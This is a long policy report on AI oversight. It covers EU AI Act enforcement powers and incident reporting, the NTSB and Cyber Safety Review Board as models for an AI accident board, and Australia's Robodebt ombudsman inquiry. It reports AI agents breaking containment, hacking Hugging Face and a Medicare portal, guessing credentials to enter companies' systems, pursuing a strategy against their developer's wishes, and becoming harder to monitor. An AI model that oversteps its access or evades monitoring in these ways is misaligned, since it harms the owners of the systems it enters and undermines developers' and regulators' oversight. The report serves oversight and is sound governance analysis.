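Before acting under Articles 79, 82 or 93, an authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, whereas the American order of June 2026 gave Anthropic 90 minutes. The authority must also state its exact grounds. In an urgent case, it can act first and hear the company afterwards. The company can challenge a national order in that country's courts and a Commission decision in the EU's General Court.

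### When following the rules is no defence

Article 79 is mainly a way of enforcing the Act's rules, although its title refers to systems "presenting a risk". As the European Commission's *Article 79* sets out, a national authority with good reason to think a system is dangerous must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. If it doesn't comply, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can ban the system from its national market. The ban counts as justified unless another country or the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system involves a banned practice.

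The authority also has to tell the other countries what went wrong. *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists four possible reasons: a banned practice, a high-risk system that fails its requirements, a breach of the transparency duties, and shortcomings in the technical standards that companies follow to show compliance. Only the last allows for a mistake by the people who wrote the rules.

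*Article 82* of the EU AI Act requires an authority that finds a high-risk system dangerous to make the company remove the danger, even if the system complies with the Act. The clause comes from ordinary product law, and the EU's rules on lifts contain a similar one.

Suppose a program that ranks emergency calls passes every required test, but after a year in use it turns out to give low priority to callers with a strong regional accent. The authority can order a fix even though the company has broken no requirement of the Act. Unlike OSHA, it doesn't have to show that anyone in the industry had recognised the hazard.

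The power covers risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and "other aspects of public interest protection", a phrase so broad that authorities could use the power beyond its intended purpose. The main safeguard is that the national authority must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. A government that wanted to punish a company for political reasons would therefore have to persuade the Commission. But the Commission has no fixed deadline for its decision, and the order has no expiry date.

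The bigger weakness is that Article 82 covers only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents count as systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. One of its examples is an agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Running a shop is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If a similar agent did something dangerous without breaking the Act, neither Article 79 nor Article 82 would let an authority order a fix. A separate EU product safety law fills part of this gap, but only for consumer products.

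Gardhouse and colleagues trace the problem to the Act's assumption that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. An agent that picks its own tools and plans its own steps doesn't fit that assumption well.

### The power to withdraw a model

Article 93 matters more for frontier models, because it applies to the model itself, whatever people use it for. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

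1. Steps to comply with the basic duties of all general-purpose developers, such as documenting the model.
2. Measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
3. Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Oddly, the article requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting a new safeguard against systemic risk, but not before taking the model off the market. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the whole power as depending on non-compliance or a serious systemic risk. That is a sensible reading, and EU courts would expect any measure to be proportionate. Still, a company told to withdraw its main product could fairly complain that the article is vaguest about when the Commission can use its harshest measure.

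Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. But the Commission needs further proceedings to impose the fine, and it can't switch off a model itself. Article 93 has no expiry clause, whereas an Italian emergency order against a company based elsewhere in the EU lapses after three months.

The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. As with the FTC's settlements, a company might agree to more than a court would order. But the commitments have to address a systemic risk, so the Commission would struggle to justify anything like the newspaper campaign that Italy demanded of OpenAI.

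The Commission could probably use Article 93 to request safeguards from a developer that had met all its duties. The article doesn't mention compliance as a defence, and the power to request safeguards depends on the danger an evaluation finds, not on a breach. Such cases may be rare, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is so general that a developer with a seriously dangerous model will usually have failed to meet it.

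Article 90 lets a panel of independent experts send the AI Office a reasoned alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The European Commission has appointed 60 experts to the panel, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. After an alert, the Commission may demand information or evaluate the model, though it doesn't have to do either. Alerts are useful because they don't depend on a company admitting a problem. But the panel can't compel a developer to answer its questions and has to ask the Commission to do so.

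### Changing the lists without a new law

The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list by a "delegated act", a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which either can extend to six. A new use has to fall within one of the list's eight existing areas and be at least as dangerous as the uses already there. The Commission could therefore add a new kind of school software, because education is one of the areas, but not an agent that runs a shop. The EU has to pass a law to create a ninth area or ban another practice.

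The rules for general-purpose models are more flexible. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold by delegated act. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. The power to designate models below the threshold is important because a developer may find a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power.

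The Commission received these powers for five years, and they renew automatically unless Parliament or the member governments oppose renewal. Either can also revoke them at any time. The expiry clause is weak because the powers continue if nobody acts. But each change must go through an objection period, which makes it hard for the Commission to extend its own reach unnoticed. Because the procedure takes months, it can help the Commission apply lessons from the last emergency but is too slow for responding to a new one.

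### What counts as a serious incident

The Act imposes two duties to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the national authority within 15 days of learning of an incident, within ten if somebody died, and within two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

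An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are harms that have already happened. An agent that breaks into a server, looks around and leaves may cause none of them, even though a regulator would want to know about it. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems narrows the third outcome. According to A&O Shearman, only breaches that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale are reportable, such as discrimination by recruitment software.

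OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face hack but filed no report on an earlier episode involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. OpenAI also did not report its agents' activity on the German wiki.

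*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) is probably too definite in describing the missing RubyGems report as required by the Act. Euractiv acknowledges that the law isn't clear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI reads the duty to report narrowly. The episode fits none of the four outcomes if OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right. It might not fit any even if the researchers are right, because an attempted break-in that does no damage isn't obviously serious harm to property.

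Even the Hugging Face hack, the worst of OpenAI's known incidents, did not fit easily within the Act's reporting requirement. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Commission's scientific panel.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, closes some of the gap. Signatories promise to report cyber incidents and to reassess a model's risks after a serious one. But each company still judges its own case first, and the AI Office can't correct a judgement it never hears about. It would help to require developers to report every time a model enters an outside system without permission, whatever the damage, because nobody would then need to argue about whether the harm was serious.

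### Whether the powers reach models still in testing

In September 2026, after other testing incidents that year, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as permitted in the test.

The Commission thinks it can act in such cases. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. When journalists asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

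Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers disagree. They believe testing is outside the Act's reach because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. Gori described the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market. A model that escapes from a test affects the real world before the developer has put it on the market.

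The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as something a company sets out to do to gather data on how a system performs outside the laboratory. A model that escapes onto Hugging Face's servers is in the real world, but an unplanned escape does not fit this definition well.

The Commission has better arguments for applying the Act before a model is released. It says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, a duty that would make little sense if the law didn't apply until release. An unreleased version also often comes from the same training run as a model already on sale, and the Commission's guidelines treat both as one model. On that view, OpenAI can't avoid the law by keeping a version of its model in-house. The case for applying the law is weaker for an entirely new model that no customer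 has used.

Even if the Commission is right, its strongest remedies don't suit these cases. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, noted that a company can also say it has shut down the model and is using a different one. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. Cutting off access would have stopped several of the 2026 incidents. The Commission could request this under Article 93, but only after an evaluation.

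Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has enough legal power. He told Soares that it can already get access to models, test them and demand changes, but that it needs political backing, money and expertise. Benifei has an obvious interest in defending his own law, and the last power he lists, restricting or recalling models, applies to those "placed on the EU market", which is the limit that worries the lawyers.

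The location of an incident could also matter. The Medicare portal breach took place in Australia, while Article 93's power to request safeguards depends on a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission could reasonably argue that the same agent might attack a European hospital next, but it would have to show that from an incident outside the EU.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

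The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had told developers beforehand not to expect a sudden change. It said that informal "technical compliance dialogues" would remain its "first tool of choice" and that formal powers were for cases where these were not enough.

The European Commission first used these powers in the last week of August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected the models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Developers must answer, and if one doesn't, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

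The agent incidents got their own inquiry. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin recounts from a report in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and then contributed questions. The companies had to describe every case in which a model broke containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had since changed, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

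Asking for every case is a good way around the definition problem, because a company has to answer even if it doesn't consider an incident serious. But the Commission has to know enough to ask. By early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face hack, it had not announced any measure under Article 93.

That is slow next to the ten days Italy's privacy authority took to stop ChatGPT, but it is easier to defend than it looks. The Commission's powers began only after the hack, and OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during testing, so the immediate danger was smaller by the time officials could act. It is less clear whether the AI Office could move faster in a real emergency, since only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety before the powers took effect, according to Agence Europe.

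In November, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders asking for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The RubyGems case supports this warning more than the call for escalation, because the Commission could not have escalated a case it hadn't heard of.

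The powers over systems are more limited for now. In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to delaying the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some types and 2 August 2028 for others. Until then, Articles 73 and 82 will have little practical effect because they apply only to high-risk systems, and Article 79 can be used mainly against banned practices and breaches of transparency requirements. If an authority found today that a program was misjudging emergency calls because of callers' accents, the authority would probably have to rely on older laws about discrimination or data protection.

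## Accident boards that investigate but cannot give orders

The European Commission, which can fine OpenAI and Anthropic, asked both companies to describe every case in which a model had broken containment. An investigation board separates the job of gathering evidence from the job of imposing fines. The best-known example is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and many serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It can explain what went wrong and recommend changes, but it can't force an airline, a carmaker or a regulator to make them.

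### How the NTSB gets its evidence

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and moved it out in 1974. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* explains that the department regulates and runs parts of the transport system, so an accident may expose the department's own mistakes. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, and the Senate confirms them.

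The board can subpoena witnesses and documents, inspect wreckage and records, and ask a federal court to enforce its demands, but it gets much of its evidence through cooperation. Companies, agencies and unions with relevant expertise join an inquiry as "parties" and lend it their specialists, who work in groups led by NTSB staff. In *Written Testimony on NTSB Preliminary Report*, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, listed the parties to the inquiry into a 2025 collision near Washington, including the Army, the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer, the controllers' union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control.

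Parties may propose findings, but they take no part in deciding the cause and can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. In April 2018 the board expelled Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash in California because the company had published its own account while the investigation was going on. (Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.)

An engine maker's engineers know the engine best, but they also have the most reason to blame something else. The board reduces this problem by inviting parties with opposing interests to join the investigation, so a pilots' union can object if a manufacturer blames the pilots.

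By law, nobody can use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Claimants can still use the factual material investigators collect, so they lose only the board's opinion about the cause. When the board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the department must reply in writing within 90 days with either a timetable for adopting it or reasons for refusing, but private companies have no such duty.

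Being unable to give orders helps the board get facts. If an engineer admits to skipping a test, the board cannot fine her employer, so she has less reason to hide it and the employer's lawyers have less reason to contest every detail. The board also has no earlier approvals to defend, so it can freely blame the regulator. It is hard to know how much more candid this makes witnesses, because they also know that the board can subpoena them and that they can still lose their jobs over what they say.

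One drawback is that outsiders can hardly check the board's conclusions. In 2015 a federal appeals court refused to review a report in which the board blamed a young pilot for a crash that killed her and four fellow students. The court's reason was that the report had no legal consequences. The board had already refused her father's request to reconsider.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published helicopter route along the Potomac River that crossed the approach to one runway. NTSB (2025) calculated that a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

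Homendy told the Senate that commercial planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The board found these warning signs within six weeks of the crash, in data that the FAA could have examined years earlier.

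The government had restricted helicopters near the airport after the crash, but only until 31 March. On 11 March, 41 days after the collision, the board made two urgent recommendations, which it could do without first establishing the cause. It asked the FAA to ban helicopters from part of Route 4 whenever planes were using certain runways, and to give the helicopters another route. The U.S. Department of Transportation accepted both recommendations the same day, according to its *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Permanent FAA Actions* (2025). Three days later, the FAA (2025) announced that it was closing that part of the route permanently. A formal rule followed in January 2026, according to AIN's *FAA Makes KDCA Helicopter Restrictions Permanent* (2026).

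The regulator gave the first order before the board had recommended anything. The board's evidence then made it very hard to let the restriction lapse.

The full investigation took a year. At a public meeting on 27 January 2026, the board approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

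*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes the last minutes before the collision. The controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to another runway, but they never heard that word because of poor reception. About 20 seconds before the collision, he told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. The crew had twice said they could see the jet. The controller was handling helicopters and planes together, although the tower had enough staff that night to split the job.

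The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA first among the causes, because it placed a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and ignored recommendations to reduce the danger. An agency investigating itself would have found this conclusion much harder to write, when it could easily have stopped at the crew or the controller.

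### What happened to the 50 recommendations

The FAA's replies appeared on 18 May 2026, the last day of the 90-day period. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the agency considered seven of the 33 recommendations it received fully addressed and planned to finish more than half by the end of 2027. The Army received eight recommendations and agreed with at least the intent of seven.

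The board, which decides whether to close a recommendation, was less satisfied. In July, its chairwoman complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps" (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). By September, the board had labelled 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The board uses that label when an agency refuses, offers an inadequate alternative or takes too long.

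The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In the board's simulation, it would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision instead of 19.5. Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* (2026) quotes Homendy as saying that the board had recommended 17 times since 2006 that the equipment be required. In May the FAA promised to start writing rules on equipment but did not commit to a requirement.

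Congress may settle the matter. In February 2026 the board publicly opposed a House bill, partly because it left out the requirement (NTSB, 2026), and a month later it endorsed a rewritten version. On 7 December, negotiators from both chambers announced a compromise that would require the equipment on military and civilian aircraft in crowded airspace, except on special high-security missions (Associated Press, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms*, 2026). The compromise had not yet passed.

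The board's overall record looks better than this. The board says recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. But that figure leaves out open recommendations, so advice that an agency has stalled for years doesn't lower it. In 2025 the aviation office closed 17 recommendations as acceptable and eight as unacceptable, a success rate of 68%.

Some refusals may be reasonable. The board doesn't have to pay to carry out its recommendations, so it has little reason to rank them. Homendy told the Senate that the FAA and others must act on all 50 immediately, but the FAA has to consider the cost and priority of each one. That defence is weaker for ADS-B In, since American Airlines has already fitted it to more than 300 planes (NTSB, 2026).

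A body that can't give orders also does little damage if its remit grows. Congress added commercial space accidents to the NTSB's work in 2022, and the board now campaigns for particular bills, which goes well beyond investigating accidents. But Congress can ignore the campaign, so this expansion does much less harm than a growing power to shut things down.

### Self-driving cars and driver assistance

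The board has also investigated technology that regulators had barely begun to oversee. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and had set the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to turn off when the computer was driving.

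Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The board found that the driver's inattention was the immediate cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers, and Arizona's lack of oversight. It recommended that NHTSA make developers submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary, and that Arizona make companies apply before testing.

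The board made those recommendations in November 2019, 611 days after the crash. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, so the board's report was much more useful for designing later test programmes than for stopping Uber's.

The board's advice to Tesla had even less effect. In September 2017, after the fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the board asked six carmakers to limit driver assistance to the conditions it was designed for and to monitor drivers' attention better. Five replied, but Tesla still had not 881 days later, when the board met to conclude the California inquiry. Homendy complained again in October 2021. Tesla strengthened its attention checks in December 2023, under pressure from NHTSA.

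### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Joe Biden created a similar body for hacking incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, by executive order in May 2021. Its members were officials and private experts who served part-time under the Department of Homeland Security. The board had no subpoena power, and some members worked for technology companies, which created a conflict of interest when the board investigated a competitor.

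The board could still criticize companies bluntly. In 2024 it reported that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

By the end of that year the board was examining Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, saying it wanted to stop misusing resources. The dismissals included this board's members, so nobody was left to finish the inquiry.

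The department could do this because Congress had not created the board. Biden had ordered the homeland security secretary to set it up under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002, which gives the secretary a general power to establish advisory committees and appoint their members. No statute gave the members fixed terms or required anyone to complete an investigation, so a new administration could dismiss them all by letter.

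The NTSB has better protection, though less than it used to. Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, during the Washington inquiry. He did so although the statute limits removal in the same terms that once protected FTC commissioners, and the Supreme Court's 2026 decision on those commissioners probably weakens that limit further. But a president can't abolish the NTSB or its duty to investigate without Congress, and its staff finished the inquiry. An AI board would need at least its existence and its duty to investigate written into statute, because an inquiry into a large developer could easily outlast the administration that opened it.

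### Which AI incidents a board would take

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled partly on the NTSB. A board for today's AI would first need a definition of the incidents it investigates, which are harder to recognise than plane crashes.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that existing definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must actually occur. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only actual harm, and the EU's legal duty to report serious incidents also covers only actual harm. It is also unclear how to separate one incident from another when the same fault appears in thousands of copies of a model.

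The Washington collision is a good reason to include near misses, since the data contained more than 15,000 close encounters before anybody died. Under the OECD's definition, a board might have had to ignore the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which did little damage but revealed a dangerous failure.

A broad definition would bring in far too many cases to investigate fully. The NTSB has the same problem and leaves most of its reports to staff. Its members voted on only 18 of the 1,436 investigation reports it adopted in 2025. An AI board could likewise record every break-in by an agent and reserve long inquiries for the few from which developers might learn something new.

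### When to escalate a case

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a way to sort cases. They don't propose a board. Their framework is meant to decide which incidents need an international response, by asking eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military uses, apply?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
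4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Will permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure other systems might share?

A "yes" to the third question leads to immediate escalation, even if no harm has followed. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report smallpox from the first case. If the answer to the fourth is "yes", officials assess the related incidents together, because harms that look minor one at a time can be serious in total. At its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and officials assessing any single image would have missed the scale.

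Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for neither. The test was fairly easy, because the same team wrote the criteria and chose the cases. One of the two alerts concerned an autonomous agent that pursued its own strategy against its developer's wishes. An alert may be enough for foreign governments, but an accident board should open a full inquiry into such a case, so it would need a lower threshold than the framework sets for escalation.

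The framework works badly for harms that never become a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's figures, around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Always opening an inquiry at that level would not help identify unusual increases, but never opening one would leave the harm uninvestigated. They suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise above a set tolerance. A sudden increase in distressed users after a model update would then trigger an inquiry. This seems sensible, but companies would first have to agree on how to count such users.

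### Access to models and logs

Investigators would need to know both what the model did and what the company knew. Sidhu and colleagues list technical records such as users' interactions with a system, an agent's actions and any changes to its task or permissions. They also want organisational records, including design changes after release, documented safeguards and the company's procedures for approving decisions and escalating problems. The NTSB relied on both kinds of evidence in Washington, using cockpit recordings to work out what happened in the last minutes and the FAA's missing route reviews to explain why the danger had lasted for years.

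Logs alone may not explain an AI incident, because a model can respond differently to the same task. A developer should have to preserve the exact model version, its instructions, its tools and the test environment, so that investigators can rerun the task many times and change one thing at a time. In the Medicare case, they could have checked whether the agent still broke in when told that returning without the data was acceptable. Investigators could run these tests on the company's own servers, without taking a copy of the model's weights.

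A board would need a legal right of access. When OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the Hugging Face hack, it set the terms. With subpoena power, a board could decide for itself what was relevant. Privacy is a good reason to limit that power, since logs can contain intimate conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that researchers can sometimes identify people even after a company removes their names. Privacy is less of a concern for most of the 2026 agent incidents, because they came from internal test runs, whose logs should contain few customer conversations.

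### Objections to an AI board

An AI accident board could make useful recommendations even though nobody can fully explain why a large model does what it does. The NTSB could tell that the helicopter route was dangerous without knowing what the pilots were thinking. Similarly, an AI board could establish that an agent had internet access it didn't need, that its developer had removed the usual safeguards and that nobody looked at the logs for weeks.

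Publication is a harder problem. The NTSB put over 19,000 pages of evidence from the Washington inquiry online, which let outsiders check its work. An AI board couldn't publish a working method for breaking into a server, and companies would claim that much of the rest was a trade secret. The board could withhold technical details until the developer had fixed the flaw, but would still have to publish enough for other researchers to dispute its conclusions.

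Accident boards can also be too slow. A year-long inquiry might end after the developer had replaced the model, and even the 41 days the board took to issue urgent recommendations would be too long if an agent were still attacking hospitals. Another body has to stop a failure in progress, but a board can still explain failures that other developers are likely to repeat.

Few countries have a regulator that could act on an AI accident board's recommendations. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. Almost every public body it identifies as evaluating AI lacks the power to act on the results. The NTSB can manage without such power because the FAA can close a helicopter route within days. Where no AI regulator has comparable authority, a board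 would have to address its recommendations to the developers, who could ignore them as Tesla did.

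## Ombudsmen and harms caused by automated decisions

An automated system can harm thousands of people a little at a time without causing any single event that an accident board would investigate. An ombudsman may notice the harm because some of those people complain. One person who says a computer got her benefit wrong may be mistaken, but if several hundred people say so about the same letter, the system that sent it is probably at fault. In The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023), Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the ombudsman's office, said that a rise in complaints was always a red flag.

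An ombudsman can also criticise conduct that breaks no law. Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976 lets the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, report that a decision was unreasonable, unjust or oppressive even if the agency applied the law correctly. A regulator that only checks compliance with its rules would find nothing wrong with such a decision.

Most ombudsmen who handle complaints about governments, including Australia's, can only recommend a remedy, but some who handle those about private companies can impose one. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, can order a bank to pay a customer several hundred thousand pounds.

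### How Robodebt averaged people's income

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The scheme used a computer to do simple arithmetic on a very large scale, and involved no AI.

The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, had long compared benefit claimants' reported earnings with their tax records. It found around 300,000 discrepancies a year but could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, as the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, explained in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). Staff asked the claimant for payslips and, if necessary, used legal powers to get pay records from the employer. They could estimate fortnightly income from an annual figure only when every other method had failed.

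Under the new scheme, the department stopped asking employers about people's income. From 2016 a computer system sent letters asking people to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for work they had done six years earlier. If someone didn't reply, or left gaps, the system spread the income in their tax records evenly over the period their employer said they had worked. The department expected to carry out about 783,000 of these checks in 2016–17.

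Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, not over a year. Suppose the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. (The real test was slightly more complicated.) A casual worker has the same employer all year. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. In the other half she gets no shifts and correctly claims the full benefit.

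| | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit the system thinks she was due | Not claimed | $50 |

Her annual income of $26,000 is correct, but averaging it over the year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in each fortnight when she had no work. The system calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 in each of thirteen fortnights, and bills her for $5,850 that she doesn't owe. It can add a 10% recovery fee if she doesn't reply. Averaging can also hide a real debt when someone earned a lot in a fortnight while claiming benefits, because it makes their income for that fortnight look lower than it was.

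### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Ombudsman's office received 241 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and January 2017. Complaints and enquiries about the welfare agency as a whole rose from 835 in July to 1,563 in January. The system had sent debt notices to more than 126,000 people in 2016, so only a small share of those affected had complained to the office, but their complaints were enough to start an investigation.

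Glenn investigated quickly, publishing his findings in April 2017, about seven months after the first complaints. By then the department had already made some changes at his office's request, such as printing a helpline number in its letters. His report describes five people whose debts shrank when staff reviewed them properly. Together the five debts fell from about $16,200 to $1,200, and one man's went from $3,777 to nothing. These people had all complained, so their cases can't show how often the system was wrong. The department couldn't show that either, and when Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high, it admitted that it had done no modelling.

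Glenn explained that the law used a fortnightly test and that tax records lacked the detail needed to apply it. He still said he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. His eight recommendations covered things such as clearer letters, help with finding old payslips and support for vulnerable people. He told the department to consider, before it expanded the system, how to avoid recovering too much, but he did not say that averaging was unlawful or that it should stop.

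This treated a legal problem as a communication problem. A clearer letter might have led the worker in the example to send in her payslips, but if she had lost them, she would still have received a false bill. The complaints procedure also made it easier for the department to leave the fault uncorrected. The department corrected the debts of people who persisted and went on billing everyone else in the same way.

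### What the department hid

The Ombudsman's office did not have all the facts. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, officials did not mention this advice when they met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January 2017. They later handed over a document that combined it with more favourable advice from 2017, and said the 2014 advice concerned a different plan. This explanation was false, and the department withheld the instructions to its lawyers that would have shown that.

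The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, then a deputy secretary at the department, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer her for prosecution, because her admissions to it could not be used in a criminal court and the other evidence was too weak.

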